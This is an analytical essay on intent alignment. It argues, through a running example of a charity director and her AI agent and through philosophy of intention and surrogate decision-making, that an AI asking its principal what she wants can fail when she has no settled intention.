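# Unformed and constructed intentions as a limit on asking an AI's principal what is wanted

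## The claim that an AI can ask its principal what is wanted

Intent alignment is the aim of building an AI that tries to do what its principal intends. The principal is the person or body the AI acts for and takes instructions from, such as a user, an employer or a company's board. Value alignment is the larger aim of building an AI that acts on what is good, or on what people value, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Researchers who think intent alignment is easier usually argue, in some form, that nobody has written down human values precisely enough for a machine to act on, but an AI that is unsure what its principal wants can ask. A query is a question an AI asks its principal to find out what the principal wants.

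The claim is sound as long as the principal has an answer. Research on preferences and some philosophy of action suggest that people often have no settled intention about a detail until somebody raises it, and that their answer then depends partly on how they are asked.

This invented example will be used throughout. The director of a small charity tells an AI agent that can send letters and move funds by itself to close the charity's scholarship programme and move the money to tutoring. She has thought a good deal about the tutoring, but not about the students who are halfway through courses that the scholarships pay for. The agent notices these students and asks her what should happen to them, but she may not yet have an intention about them for it to find out.

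### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives a widely used definition of alignment. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano uses "operator" for the principal, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he called the same property "intent alignment". The definition concerns only motive. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that H would mind some side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

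Christiano reads "what H wants" de dicto, meaning that the AI aims at whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. In his example, the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, and it still counts as aligned even though H prefers oranges. An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it could also be wrong about whether to ask.

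In the fruit case, H already prefers oranges, and the AI doesn't know this but could find out by asking. The scholarship case may differ because there may be nothing the director wants for the students. If so, an agent that sincerely aims at whatever she wants for them has a faultless motive, but the definition gives it no guidance.

Christiano called the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He has also said that by "want" he means some idealization that is hard to define, not something as narrow as a passing wish. That makes the definition more plausible, but it also makes it less clear that H could immediately say what H wants in this sense.

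### Following instructions and checking

The alignment researcher Seth Herd makes the fullest case for relying on the principal's answers. Since 2024 he has argued that developers should aim their first artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems that match people across most intellectual work) at following instructions. His *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* calls this target personal intent alignment, in which the AI serves the short-term wants or instructions of one person or a few. Herd contrasts it with a sovereign AGI, which acts on its own understanding of human values. He thinks value alignment is the better outcome almost by definition, but probably harder to achieve.

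Language models already have an approximate grasp of what people mean, and Herd thinks this is enough for following instructions but not for acting on values unsupervised. An AI that roughly wants to do what its principal says can refine its understanding of what the principal means. He grants that an AI with roughly human values could refine those too, but the principal of an instruction-following AI can also correct it by telling it to explain its motives or to shut down while somebody adjusts it. Herd would also give the AI a standing instruction to check that it has understood before it acts. He calls the combination "do what I mean and check", and he expects it to prevent most of the disasters in which a machine carries out a request too literally. He concedes that the scheme has a large drawback, which is that it leaves fallible and selfish people in charge of very powerful systems.

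Herd's model is a good employee. When the boss first wants a report, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee does not achieve them by reducing sales of another. When the boss wants a European division, the employee does not commit the company to a plan, however sound, because each plan would open some opportunities and close others, and the boss will want a say.

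The boss who wants a report probably knows which one, but the boss who wants a European division may have no view at all about plans that nobody has drawn up yet, so the employee who asks is bringing the boss a decision to make. Herd does not separate the two cases, and for his purposes he may not need to. He accepts that a person's "true" intent is very hard to understand, especially over long periods, and he counts it as a merit of his proposal that the AI doesn't have to work it out. Under the proposal, the human decides what the intent is, and the AI has to understand what the human meant, with conversation to clear up the rest.

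In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd wrote that he had come to think the approach less easy, but more likely to be the one developers choose. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* objects that people have no unified intent. In reply, Herd agreed about the long term and limited his claim to the short term. The case of the scholarship students is short-term, since the agent could write to them this week.

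### Desire, preference, value and intention

"Want" covers several states of mind, and a principal who answers a query may be expressing any of them.

A person can desire something without deciding to act on it. For example, someone can desire world peace and plan no steps towards it, or feel like screaming at the boss after deciding not to. Both examples come from *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001), a study of how ordinary people tell the two states apart.

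A preference ranks one thing above another. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "the agent prefers X to Y". A preference need not commit anyone to anything. The director could have ranked tutoring above scholarships for years without ever changing the budget.

Values are more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes them as desirable goals that reach beyond specific actions and situations and serve as standards. Basic values are the general, fairly lasting things a person cares about, and the person works out specific preferences from them. The director may care about keeping faith with people who have relied on the charity, but would need to think further to work out what that means for a second-year student's fees.

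An intention is a commitment to an end or an action. It settles what a person will do and guides further planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009), philosophers largely agree that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, at least in the thin sense in which someone who acts reluctantly out of duty still wants to act. But wanting to do something does not entail intending to do it. On Michael Bratman's account, even a person's strongest desire is not enough for an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act.

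Malle and Knobe proposed that people tell a desire from an intention by the content of the attitude, its place in reasoning and the degree of commitment. To test the role of reasoning, they gave 206 undergraduates sentences with the verbs missing, such as "Carl ___ to make a large charity donation". When the sentence was presented as the result of a reason, that Carl hoped to impress his relatives, 97% of the students filled the gap with an intention verb such as "decided" or "planned". When the sentence was followed by the information that Carl knew little about charities, and so still had thinking to do, only 43% did. The experiment tested how people use words, and Malle and Knobe deliberately left aside what intentions really are. But an AI learns what its principal wants through words, and the director might say "I want the students to finish" either after thinking the matter through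 or when just starting to think about it.

The content of an intention matters because, strictly, people intend only their own actions. Of 109 college students, 94% chose "want" or "hope" to complete "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight". When "you" was removed, so that the speaker was the one coming back, 82% chose "intend" or "plan". Saying that a principal intends an AI to do something is therefore shorthand for saying that the principal intends to bring something about by means of the AI. The director, for example, intends to close the programme using the agent.

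These distinctions matter in practice. Suppose she tells the agent that she would prefer the students to finish. She has stated a ranking but has not yet committed to paying for them to finish out of the tutoring money. If the agent promised the students their fees because of that remark, it would be making a commitment that she had not made.

### Five premises

Five conditions must hold for a query to reveal an intention that binds the AI. The list is this report's own reconstruction. Neither Christiano nor Herd gives it, and either might dispute parts of it.

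1. Existence: an intention settles the point before the query.
2. Access: the principal can report that intention.
3. Neutrality: the way of asking does not determine the answer.
4. Persistence: the answer still holds when the AI acts and when the result arrives.
5. Authority: the answer entitles the AI to act on it.

Existence fails in the scholarship case if the director's decision to close the programme did not cover the current students. Her preferences may not settle the matter either, because preferences can also have gaps. Decision theorists commonly assume completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent ranks at least one of them as no worse than the other. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, people often neither meet this condition nor need to. For example, somebody who knows that she likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the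 other four.

Some of these gaps can close in only one way, because a complete ranking already exists and reflection or observation would uncover it. Others could close in several ways, and the outcome is undetermined. And some cannot close at all, as when a person cannot say whether a friend's death would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances. Asking can uncover a ranking only in the first case, and even then the answer gives only a preference, and the director would still have to decide.

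A principal can have an intention and still fail to report it when asked. The director may have decided last spring to see the current students through, but not remember this when the agent asks on a busy afternoon. If the principal is a board, the member who answers may not know what the board agreed.

Neutrality requires that the director's answer not depend on how the agent frames the query. The agent could ask whether to hold back part of the tutoring money for the enrolled students, or whether to end their funding along with everyone else's. Both questions concern the same students and money, so the director's answers must agree.

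Existence and neutrality are independent, so a person whose answer changes with the wording may still have had an intention beforehand. For example, a director who had already made up her mind might agree too quickly to a misleading summary of her decision. If she had no prior intention, she might still decide to let the students finish however the agent put the question, because she cares about keeping promises and had never had occasion to apply that here. An experiment in which wording shifts people's answers is therefore direct evidence against neutrality, but it takes a further argument to make it evidence against existence.

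Persistence matters at two dates, when the agent acts and when the director sees the consequences. She answers on Monday, the agent writes to the students on Friday, and in the autumn she learns who has dropped out. If she changes her mind by Friday, the agent will find out if it asks again, but if she changes it in the autumn, asking again can't undo the letters.

The claim about authority is moral, while the other four are factual. Even if the director's answer is clear, stable and entirely her own, it might not authorize the agent to act, for instance if the charity had signed contracts with the students. Experiments bear on authority only indirectly, by showing what kind of thing an answer is.

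### The weaker version

A defender of asking can fall back on a weaker version of the claim, which drops existence and neutrality and holds that an intention the principal forms on hearing the question is good enough. The director had no view about the students until the agent raised them. She thought for a minute and said to let them finish, and the agent can now serve that intention. Much ordinary work between people goes this way, and nobody thinks a boss's decision about a European division counts for less because an employee's memo prompted it. Herd's idea that the human decides what the intent is fits this version better than the strong one, since deciding on an intention is different from reporting one.

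The weaker version requires less access, because the director has only to state what she has just decided. It requires more persistence, because an intention formed a minute ago might change after a night's sleep or a conversation with the treasurer. But it now depends mostly on authority. Suppose that one wording of the question would have led her to let the students finish and another to cut them off. The agent chose the wording, so it helped decide what happened to them. The comparison with the employee does not remove this worry, since bosses also resent finding that a subordinate has steered them.

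The agent also needs some basis for choosing its words. It cannot rely on her intention about the students, because she has not formed one. It can follow a rule from its developer or guess at what she values, but guessing brings back a small part of the task that intent alignment was meant to avoid.

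## Intentions that leave details open

The charity director did not decide about the current students. On the best-known modern theory of intention, such gaps are a normal part of planning, and a person who tried to leave none would plan worse.

### Plans that people fill in later

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as elements of plans. Someone who intends to visit the library this afternoon considers it settled that she will go. She will normally keep the intention until the afternoon and then act on it, and meanwhile she arranges other things around it. Unlike desires, intentions also have to be consistent with one another. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman notes that he could sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. Intending both would be irrational, because he couldn't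 carry out the combined plan.

On Bratman's view, people form intentions ahead of time because they may not have time to deliberate when they need to act, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Neither purpose requires a complete plan. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He still has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and his other plans limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limo because he is meeting an old friend then. He can still take a cab or the bus, and he decides between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

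*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which sketches a design for an artificial agent, makes the clearest case for leaving plans incomplete. Any real agent, human or robot, has limited time to think, and the longer it thinks, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine its assumptions. It also has limited knowledge of the future. An agent that kept reopening its plans would save no thinking by having them, so plans should be fairly stable. But a stable plan that settled every detail of the distant future would often get details wrong. An agent should therefore commit to a goal and leave much of the rest until later.

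Bratman and colleagues distinguish two ways a plan can leave details open. It can leave a stretch of time unscheduled, as when someone has arranged her morning but has nothing fixed for part of the afternoon. Or it can fix an end and leave the means open, as when she decides to buy a book at the bookshop but not which route to take or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Leaving the means open also keeps the plan compatible with more of what might happen. If she spends all her cash at lunch, a plan to pay in cash would fail, but she can still buy the book with a card.

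She can't leave such gaps forever. At any given time, a rational planner must have filled in as much of her plan as she believes she now needs to carry it out. The director meets this condition if she believes that questions about individual students can wait until somebody drafts the letters. Delegation may change the timetable without her noticing. If she closed the programme herself, she would reach the students' names after some weeks and decide then, but an agent that can draft every letter this afternoon needs her decisions now. She has no answers to give it, though her plan may still be coherent. One might still criticize her on moral grounds for not having thought of the people most affected.

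The stability of intentions also matters when asking a principal what they want. In another of Bratman's examples, he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it through again he might go elsewhere, but it can be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway, because reconsidering takes effort and may upset other plans built around this one. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and instead rely on habits that can be more or less rigid. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objects that Bratman deliberately leaves out cases where people drop an intention without reconsidering it, as they often do when their surroundings are unstable.

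Asking a principal about something she has already decided can prompt her to reconsider it. If the agent asks the director whether she is sure about tutoring, she may reopen a decision that her staff have begun to plan around. An AI that asked about everything to be safe could therefore unsettle intentions that were good guides to what she wanted.

### Intention as a goal that one keeps

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put much of this into formal logic. They built their definition of intention on a "persistent goal", which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate in symbols. An agent x has a persistent goal of bringing about a condition φ, written P-GOAL(x, φ), when three things hold:

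1. CHOOSE(x, LATER φ): x has chosen a future in which φ comes true.
2. BEL(x, ¬φ): x believes that φ is not true yet.
3. x keeps to this choice at least until x believes that φ has come true, BEL(x, φ), or that it never will, BEL(x, □¬φ), where □ means "always".

The last condition makes the goal a commitment. A director with such a goal would keep trying to close the programme until she believed that it was closed or that closing it was impossible.

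On its own, this makes her too stubborn. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a paper on agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe such an agent as fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativized commitment, which depends on the agent's other beliefs and goals and which the agent can drop when the goal is no longer relevant. If the director wants to close the programme only because she thinks tutoring will help more children, she can abandon the closure on learning that it won't.

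The logic also has to allow for missing steps, and this caused trouble. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Under one of the original definitions, an agent that doesn't know in advance every action leading up to the fulfilment of its intention cannot fulfil it, even if it achieves the result. Creel and colleagues' remedy is to define a weaker intention:

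WEAK-INTEND(x, p) ≡ P-GOAL(x, ∃a DONE(x, a; p?))

That is, x is committed to having done some action a after which p is true, even if x has no idea yet which action that will be. They reserve a stronger sense of intention for an agent that also believes it is now carrying out a plan that will bring about p.

The phrase "some action" covers many different actions. Let p be the condition that the programme has closed and its remaining money has gone to tutoring. The charity can bring about p by paying the current students until they finish and then moving whatever is left, or by ending their funding at once. It can also use either of two bank forms. Since p comes true in every case, the formula treats the choice between ways of closing and the choice between forms alike, though the director would not. Even an exact description of what she intends doesn't show whether she left out a detail because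 it makes no difference to her or because she hasn't decided.

### Indifference and indecision

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's "Picking and Choosing" (1977) distinguishes two ways of taking an option. As Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when she is indifferent between the options and takes one without a reason for preferring it. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of seemingly identical sweets from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, since you would rather have one than none, but no reason to take any particular one. She thought it unfair to regard picking as limited to small decisions. Moving the charity's entire scholarship fund is a large decision, but it may still make no difference which form the bank receives.

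Indecision can look much the same from outside, because the undecided person also says that she doesn't prefer either option. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes someone torn between law, which offers money and status, and philosophy, which offers intellectual satisfaction and lazy mornings. The person neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers often test for the difference by improving one option slightly. If a coin is added to one of the identical sweets, you will take that one, but a slightly higher salary for the lawyer leaves the choice of career as hard as before.

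The same test distinguishes the choice between bank forms from the choice about the students. If one form takes five minutes less to fill in, that settles which form to use. But if cutting the students off would save the charity the price of a stamp, that would not help the director decide, because her difficulty is the conflict between what the charity owes these students and what it could do for other children.

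When the director is indifferent, the agent can pick for her at no loss to her. She can also pick for herself, and her choice may then be a real intention, since Bratman allows that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options so they can plan around it. Once she has told the accountant which form to expect, she has a reason to keep to it. But when she is undecided and the agent picks for her, it makes a choice she would have wanted to make herself by weighing reasons.

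### Three kinds of gap

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) applies these ideas to interactive AI. It classifies systems by six properties of the intent they act on. One of these, the gap, is what a system's design assumes about the details the user has not specified. The paper defines "intent" as the condition that a desire or an intention places on the outcome, so a system can act on a user's intent even when the user has only a desire and has not committed to anything.

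A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable way of settling it would satisfy the user. The choice of bank form is an example. If the agent asks which form to use, the director will most likely answer "whichever", and the question will only have taken up the director's time. Some of the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed avoid the question by filling in a default and letting the user change it. In Sonora, a program for building soundscapes by voice, a user can ask for a sound without giving its volume or position, and the program supplies them.

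Now suppose that the board agreed in the spring that the programme would end on 31 August, and that the director forgot to tell the agent. The end date is *underexpressed*, meaning that the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. Ram and colleagues describe this as a gap in the expression of the intent and not in the intent itself. Asking works here as its defenders expect, because the director can answer "31 August", and her answer can be right or wrong. If she says July by mistake, the board's minutes will show the error.

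The fate of the current students is *indeterminate*, meaning that the director hasn't settled it but isn't indifferent to it either. If she were shown alternatives, she would accept some and reject others, and in doing so she would form the missing condition. If the agent asks what should happen to the students and she says that they should finish, there are no minutes or earlier decision to check her answer against. She might be deciding badly, but because she is deciding as she answers, she can't be misreporting an earlier decision.

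The agent could ask all three questions in the same words: "What would you like me to do about this?" She would answer the one about the form by picking an option, the one about the date by reporting what she and the board have already decided, and the one about the students by making a decision. Ram and colleagues make the same point about follow-up questions in general. They distinguish diagnostic questions, which narrow down an answer the user already has, from exploratory ones, which help her build an answer she has not fully formed, and they note that the two look very similar.

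The agent can't see which kind of gap it faces, so it can mistake one for another. If it treats what happens to the students as an underconstrained detail, it will apply a default, perhaps ending their payments along with everything else because that is the simplest way to close an account. If it treats the same question as an underexpressed detail, it may ask the director to confirm that payments stop in August and take her hurried "yes" as something she had already decided. The agent can also make the opposite error and treat the end date as open when the board has already decided it. It may then offer the director three possible dates, and she may choose a new one because she has forgotten the board's decision.

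Ram and colleagues' categories are harder to apply than these examples suggest. They write that users may leave an underconstrained detail open "whether deliberately or without considering it". The director never considered the students either, so a detail can't be indeterminate just because she hasn't thought about it. Whether it is indeterminate depends on how she would react if someone showed her the alternatives, and an agent often can't learn that without showing them to her.

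It can also be hard to tell underexpressed details from indeterminate ones. In one of Ram and colleagues' examples of an underexpressed intent, a parent uses Gensors, a program that lets people describe things for a camera to watch for. The parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" without being able to state the criteria. The parent plausibly does know that drawing on the wall counts, but is less likely to have a view already on every borderline case, such as a toddler quietly moving all the shoes into the bath. A parent who sees a picture of that and says "yes, that too" may be recognizing an instance of an existing standard or extending the standard to a new case, and would give the same reply either way.

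### What 198 systems assume about their users

To see how existing systems handle intent, Ram and colleagues searched eleven conferences and journals in human-computer interaction for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. They found 1,352 records. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts and agreed to exclude 977, then excluded another 182 after reading the full texts. The team added five papers they already knew of, for a total of 198.

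The same two researchers both coded a random sample of 50 papers, discussed their differences, coded the 50 again and resolved the remaining disagreements through discussion. They divided the other 148 between them, so only one person coded each paper. They don't report how often they agreed before discussion, which matters for categories this fine.

Underconstrained and indeterminate gaps make up a large part of the collection, though Ram and colleagues give no percentages. Designers tend to match the method to the gap. Their systems mostly generate possibilities for indeterminate intents, break the request into adjustable parts for underconstrained ones, and propose a reading that the user can correct for underexpressed ones. Most systems keep to a single method even when the user's situation changes. Ram and colleagues conclude that designers usually try to work out how to express the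 user's intended outcome, not whether the user has formed one. This seems somewhat at odds with the large number of indeterminate gaps, unless the designers assume that users know their general aim and are undecided only about details.

Following Bratman, Ram and colleagues looked for systems that treat a desire, which a system may weigh against other things or set aside, differently from an intention, which it is supposed to carry out. They found almost none. In the overwhelming majority of the papers, the system acts on whatever the user communicates. If the director said "I want the students to finish" while still thinking aloud, such a system would treat it the same way as her final decision. Ram and colleagues suggest that an AI might show a preview when the user's commitment is weak and act only when it is firm, and that users could mark an intention as provisional. They also found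 that few systems record which parts of an intent came from the user and which from the system, which makes it harder to tell later whose intention it was.

The review is good evidence of what designers assume about users, but little evidence of what users actually want. Ram and colleagues coded the intentions each system was designed for, because a paper describing a system can't show what was in the user's mind. VIVID writes four versions of a dialogue for a lecturer, who selects the one that best fits a teaching purpose she is assumed to have already, so it is coded as closing an underexpressed gap. StoryEnsemble generates personas, problems and solutions from very little input, and its users are assumed to develop a design by selecting among them, so it is coded as closing an indeterminate gap. The coding would be the same even if a particular lecturer had no clear purpose until she read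 the four dialogues, or a particular designer knew all along what she was looking for.

The collection also isn't typical of the work people might give an AI agent, because it covers writing, coding, design and other open-ended creative tasks but leaves out systems for operational control. People who sketch often expect to discover what they want as they go. Someone who tells an agent to move a charity's money may have decided much more beforehand, or may only think they have.

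### Existence, one detail at a time

The existence premise, that an intention settles the point before the query, can hold for one detail of a principal's instruction and fail for another. In the director's instruction, it holds for the end date but fails for the bank form and the students. The failure does no harm for the form, because any answer will do, but for the students it leaves the agent without something it needs.

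Even there, the director's existing intentions rule some answers out, much as Bratman's appointment with his friend ruled out the afternoon limo. If she has firmly decided to open the tutoring centre in September and has signed the lease, the agent can rule out any arrangement for the students that would leave the centre with no money. But several arrangements would probably remain, and Bratman chooses among the remaining options by weighing his desires. The agent would have to weigh the director's desires for her or ask her to do it.

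A defender of asking could reply that most open details resemble the form or the date, and details like the students' fate are rare. Ram and colleagues' review can't show how rare they are, but Bratman's reasons for leaving plans incomplete suggest where to expect them. People leave open what lies far ahead, what depends on facts they don't yet have, and what they think they can decide later. A principal who delegates an entire end, such as closing a programme, leaves many more such details to the agent than one who delegates a narrow step, such as paying one invoice. The existence premise is therefore likely to fail most often where the agent has the most freedom to act.

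Someone could also deny that it fails for the students. People intend many things they aren't thinking about. The director has always kept the charity's promises, so perhaps she already intended, in this dispositional sense, to see the students through. If she did, her answer to the agent reports an intention she had never put into words.

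## Standing intentions and what the principal would have wanted if asked

Someone who means to renew her passport before June still means to while she is asleep. Beliefs persist in the same way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief*, ordinary adults believe far more than they can have in mind at any one moment. If the director had a standing intention to see the current students through, the existence premise holds after all, and the agent's question only reminds her of that intention.

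### Having an intention and being ready to form one

Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) argues that philosophers credit people with too many *dispositional beliefs*. These are beliefs a person already holds while not thinking about them, such as her belief about which street she lives on. Suppose someone is talking excitedly at a noisy dinner. If a friend asks whether she is talking too loudly, she will believe at once that she is. It doesn't follow that she believed it a moment earlier, when she was thinking only about her story. She had a *disposition to believe* it, which means she was ready to form the belief as soon as the matter came up.

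She already has a belief about her street and retrieves it when the friend asks, but she forms her belief about her voice in response to the question. In both cases she consciously believes her answer and gives it without hesitation, so the friend can't tell from the answer whether she retrieved the belief or just formed it.

The distinction carries over to intentions. One director might have decided last spring to pay the current students until they finish, and not thought about it since. Another might never have considered them, but she is conscientious and would decide within seconds to pay. When the agent asks, both say "Let them finish, of course," but only the first had a dispositional intention before the agent asked. If the agent had cut the students off without asking, it would have gone against the first director's decision. Doing so would also have been bad under the second director,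 who would have rejected it, but it would not have gone against any decision she had made.

### How to tell them apart

One test of a standing intention is whether it already guides the person's planning. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* draws on Gilbert Ryle's view that a belief shows itself in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so readily, agrees when others say it, and skates warily if she skates at all. An intention to see the students through should show itself just as widely. The first director keeps their fees in next year's budget. She turns down a second room for the tutoring centre because she is counting on that money, and she objects when the treasurer proposes to spend it. The second director does none of this, and her readiness shows itself only when somebody asks and she decides.

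An agent with access to the budget can apply this test without asking the director. The test can miss an intention, though, because a decision she made last night may have left no trace yet, and some intentions need no preparation before the day itself.

Another test is whether she would feel reminded or would have to decide. The first director would say something like "Yes, we settled that." Speed is a poor guide, because people can decide quickly or be slow to remember. Her response to an objection is more revealing. If told that the fees will come to £40,000, the first director would ask whether that is a good enough reason to reopen the matter, since people are normally reluctant to reconsider their intentions, while the second would weigh the cost along with everything else in making up her mind. The feeling of being reminded is also weaker evidence than the planning, because a person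 might mistake a fresh decision for an old one.

General policies complicate both tests. Suppose the director firmly intends the charity to keep its promises and knows that it promised these students three years of funding, but has never connected the two. If nothing else is relevant, she only has to draw an inference, and she seems to have been committed to paying them all along. But suppose she has also decided that the scholarship money will go to tutoring this year. The two commitments conflict and neither includes a rule about which takes priority, so she will have to decide. The questions an agent has most reason to ask are often of this second kind, because the agent could have worked out any detail that followed plainly from the principal's policies.

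Dispositional intentions therefore preserve the existence premise for decisions the principal has made and forgotten, and for plain consequences of her policies, but not for the second director. Her defender could say that this hardly matters, because everyone knows what she would have said if asked.

### Why "if asked" is hard to pin down

On this counterfactual reading, a principal wants x on some point if and only if she would answer x if asked about it. The reading applies equally well to both directors. It also gives an agent that can't reach its principal something to aim for.

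Medicine has long used a standard of this form. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. The *substituted judgment standard* directs the surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided if she were competent. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, argues that this instruction is incomplete because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what beliefs, mood and circumstances to give her. The surrogate could imagine her as she was when last competent, at her most capable, or fully informed and free of pressure from others, and she might decide differently in each case. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen conclude in *What the patient would have decided* that the usual formulation gives surrogates little or no guidance.

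"If asked" also leaves open who asks, when and how. The agent might ask the director on a busy Friday and mention the cost first, or on Monday after she has reread the charity's letters to the students. A student's mother might ask her instead. Experiments on question wording give good reason to expect that some of her answers would differ. If they would, the counterfactual reading attributes incompatible wants to her unless somebody chooses one way of asking as the right one.

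### When asking changes what it tests

In 1978 Robert Shope coined the name *conditional fallacy* for a mistake people make when they define a thing's state by what would happen under some condition. The mistake is to overlook that bringing about the condition could change that state. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a device that illustrates this. Suppose we define a live wire as one through which current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin's device sits on a dead wire, detects any conductor that touches the wire, and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the wire is live by the definition, even though it is actually dead until one does.

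A query can work like Martin's device. The second director has no intention about the students until the agent's question leads her to form one. On the counterfactual reading, she had that intention all along. That reading also implies that nobody can be undecided about something they would decide if asked, which is plainly wrong.

The counterfactual reading can also override a decision the principal actually made. Suppose the director did decide last spring to stop every payment in August, including those to current students. If the agent asked her about students halfway through their courses, she would picture them and change her mind. On the counterfactual reading, she already wants to keep paying them. An agent that relied on this reading and didn't ask would pay them against her actual decision. That might be the better outcome, but the agent couldn't defend it as carrying out what she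 intended.

The medical standard has a similar problem, which Wierenga raised in 1983 and Nagasawa (2008) took up with cases derived from his. Surrogates must judge whether a patient in a permanent coma would refuse life support if she were competent. But if she were competent, she wouldn't be in a coma, and she would presumably want to live. Broström thinks a few clarifications can fix this, such as imagining the patient competent just long enough to decide about the coma she is actually in. In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, Johansson and Broström (2011) doubt that such technical repairs, which rely on comparing possible worlds, capture the moral point of the standard even where they avoid the logical problem. The repair also doesn't help with the director, because it holds fixed the situation that the answer is about, while her difficulty is that the question changes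 her state of mind.

### A hypothetical answer decides nothing

When the director says "Let them finish", she informs the agent and also settles the matter, so she can plan around it and her staff can hold her to it. None of this has happened if she merely would have said it if asked. Similarly, a neighbour who would have promised you her car if you had asked has not promised it, and she does nothing wrong by selling it.

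Writers on medical ethics stress this difference. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's remark that advance directives, which are written instructions for a person's future medical care, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A directive is evidence of what the patient probably wants, but it is also an act by which she decides. Broström considers the usual reasons for respecting a competent person's choices, such as the value of choosing freely and being accountable for one's choices. He argues that they don't carry over to choices the person never made, though he allows that there may be other reasons that do. He suggests instead that a surrogate shows the patient respect by trying to decide as she would have. On that view, an inaccurate guess does no moral harm in itself. This may comfort a grieving relative,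 but it is less reassuring when an agent has already moved the charity's money based on such a guess.

### Answers that survive every reasonable way of asking

The best defence of the counterfactual reading relies on all the reasonable ways of asking the director about a detail, rather than a single right way. She counts as wanting x if and only if she would answer x to all of them. If her answer would change with the wording or the day, she counts as wanting nothing in particular on the point.

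This proposal is an improvement. Suppose the agent could close the accounts sooner by forging students' signatures. The director has never considered this, but she would say no however anyone raised it, and an agent that needed to ask would be a poor one. Much of what people call obvious is like this. The proposal also answers Broström's complaint that a defender must either specify the imagined situation or explain why how it is specified doesn't matter, because it doesn't matter when every specification yields the same answer.

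The test gives no answer about the students, though, if the director would protect them when asked whether to end their funding but would refuse when asked whether to hold back part of the tutoring money. It also gives no answer about the bank form if she would take whichever one the agent mentioned first. So the test doesn't distinguish a detail she doesn't care about from one she cares about very much but hasn't settled. An agent that treats the lack of an answer as permission to choose will be right about the form but may seriously harm the students.

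The result also depends on which ways of asking count as reasonable. If W contains only calm, neutral questions from the agent, most of the director's answers will agree, but someone has to justify leaving out questions from the student's mother. If W also includes questions from the mother and the treasurer, and questions put to the director after a sleepless night, few of the director's answers on difficult matters will stay the same across W. Even unanimous answers don't remove the conditional fallacy. If every way of asking would lead the director to form the same intention, we can say what she would decide, but she still hasn't decided it.

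The agent can't run the test by asking the principal repeatedly, because once she has answered one version of a question, she will hear the next as a follow-up and may repeat her answer to be consistent. The agent would have to predict her answers to questions it never asks.

### How well relatives predict

Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, write that most clinical ethicists have at some point wondered what a patient would say if they could talk to her now. Researchers have tested how well the people closest to patients can answer that question. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked each patient whether she would want a given treatment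 in hypothetical situations where she could not decide, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked her surrogate to predict her answer. Over 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall either, although a small 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* did link earlier discussion to more accurate predictions. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the 2006 review also found that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58% about treatment if the patient had dementia.

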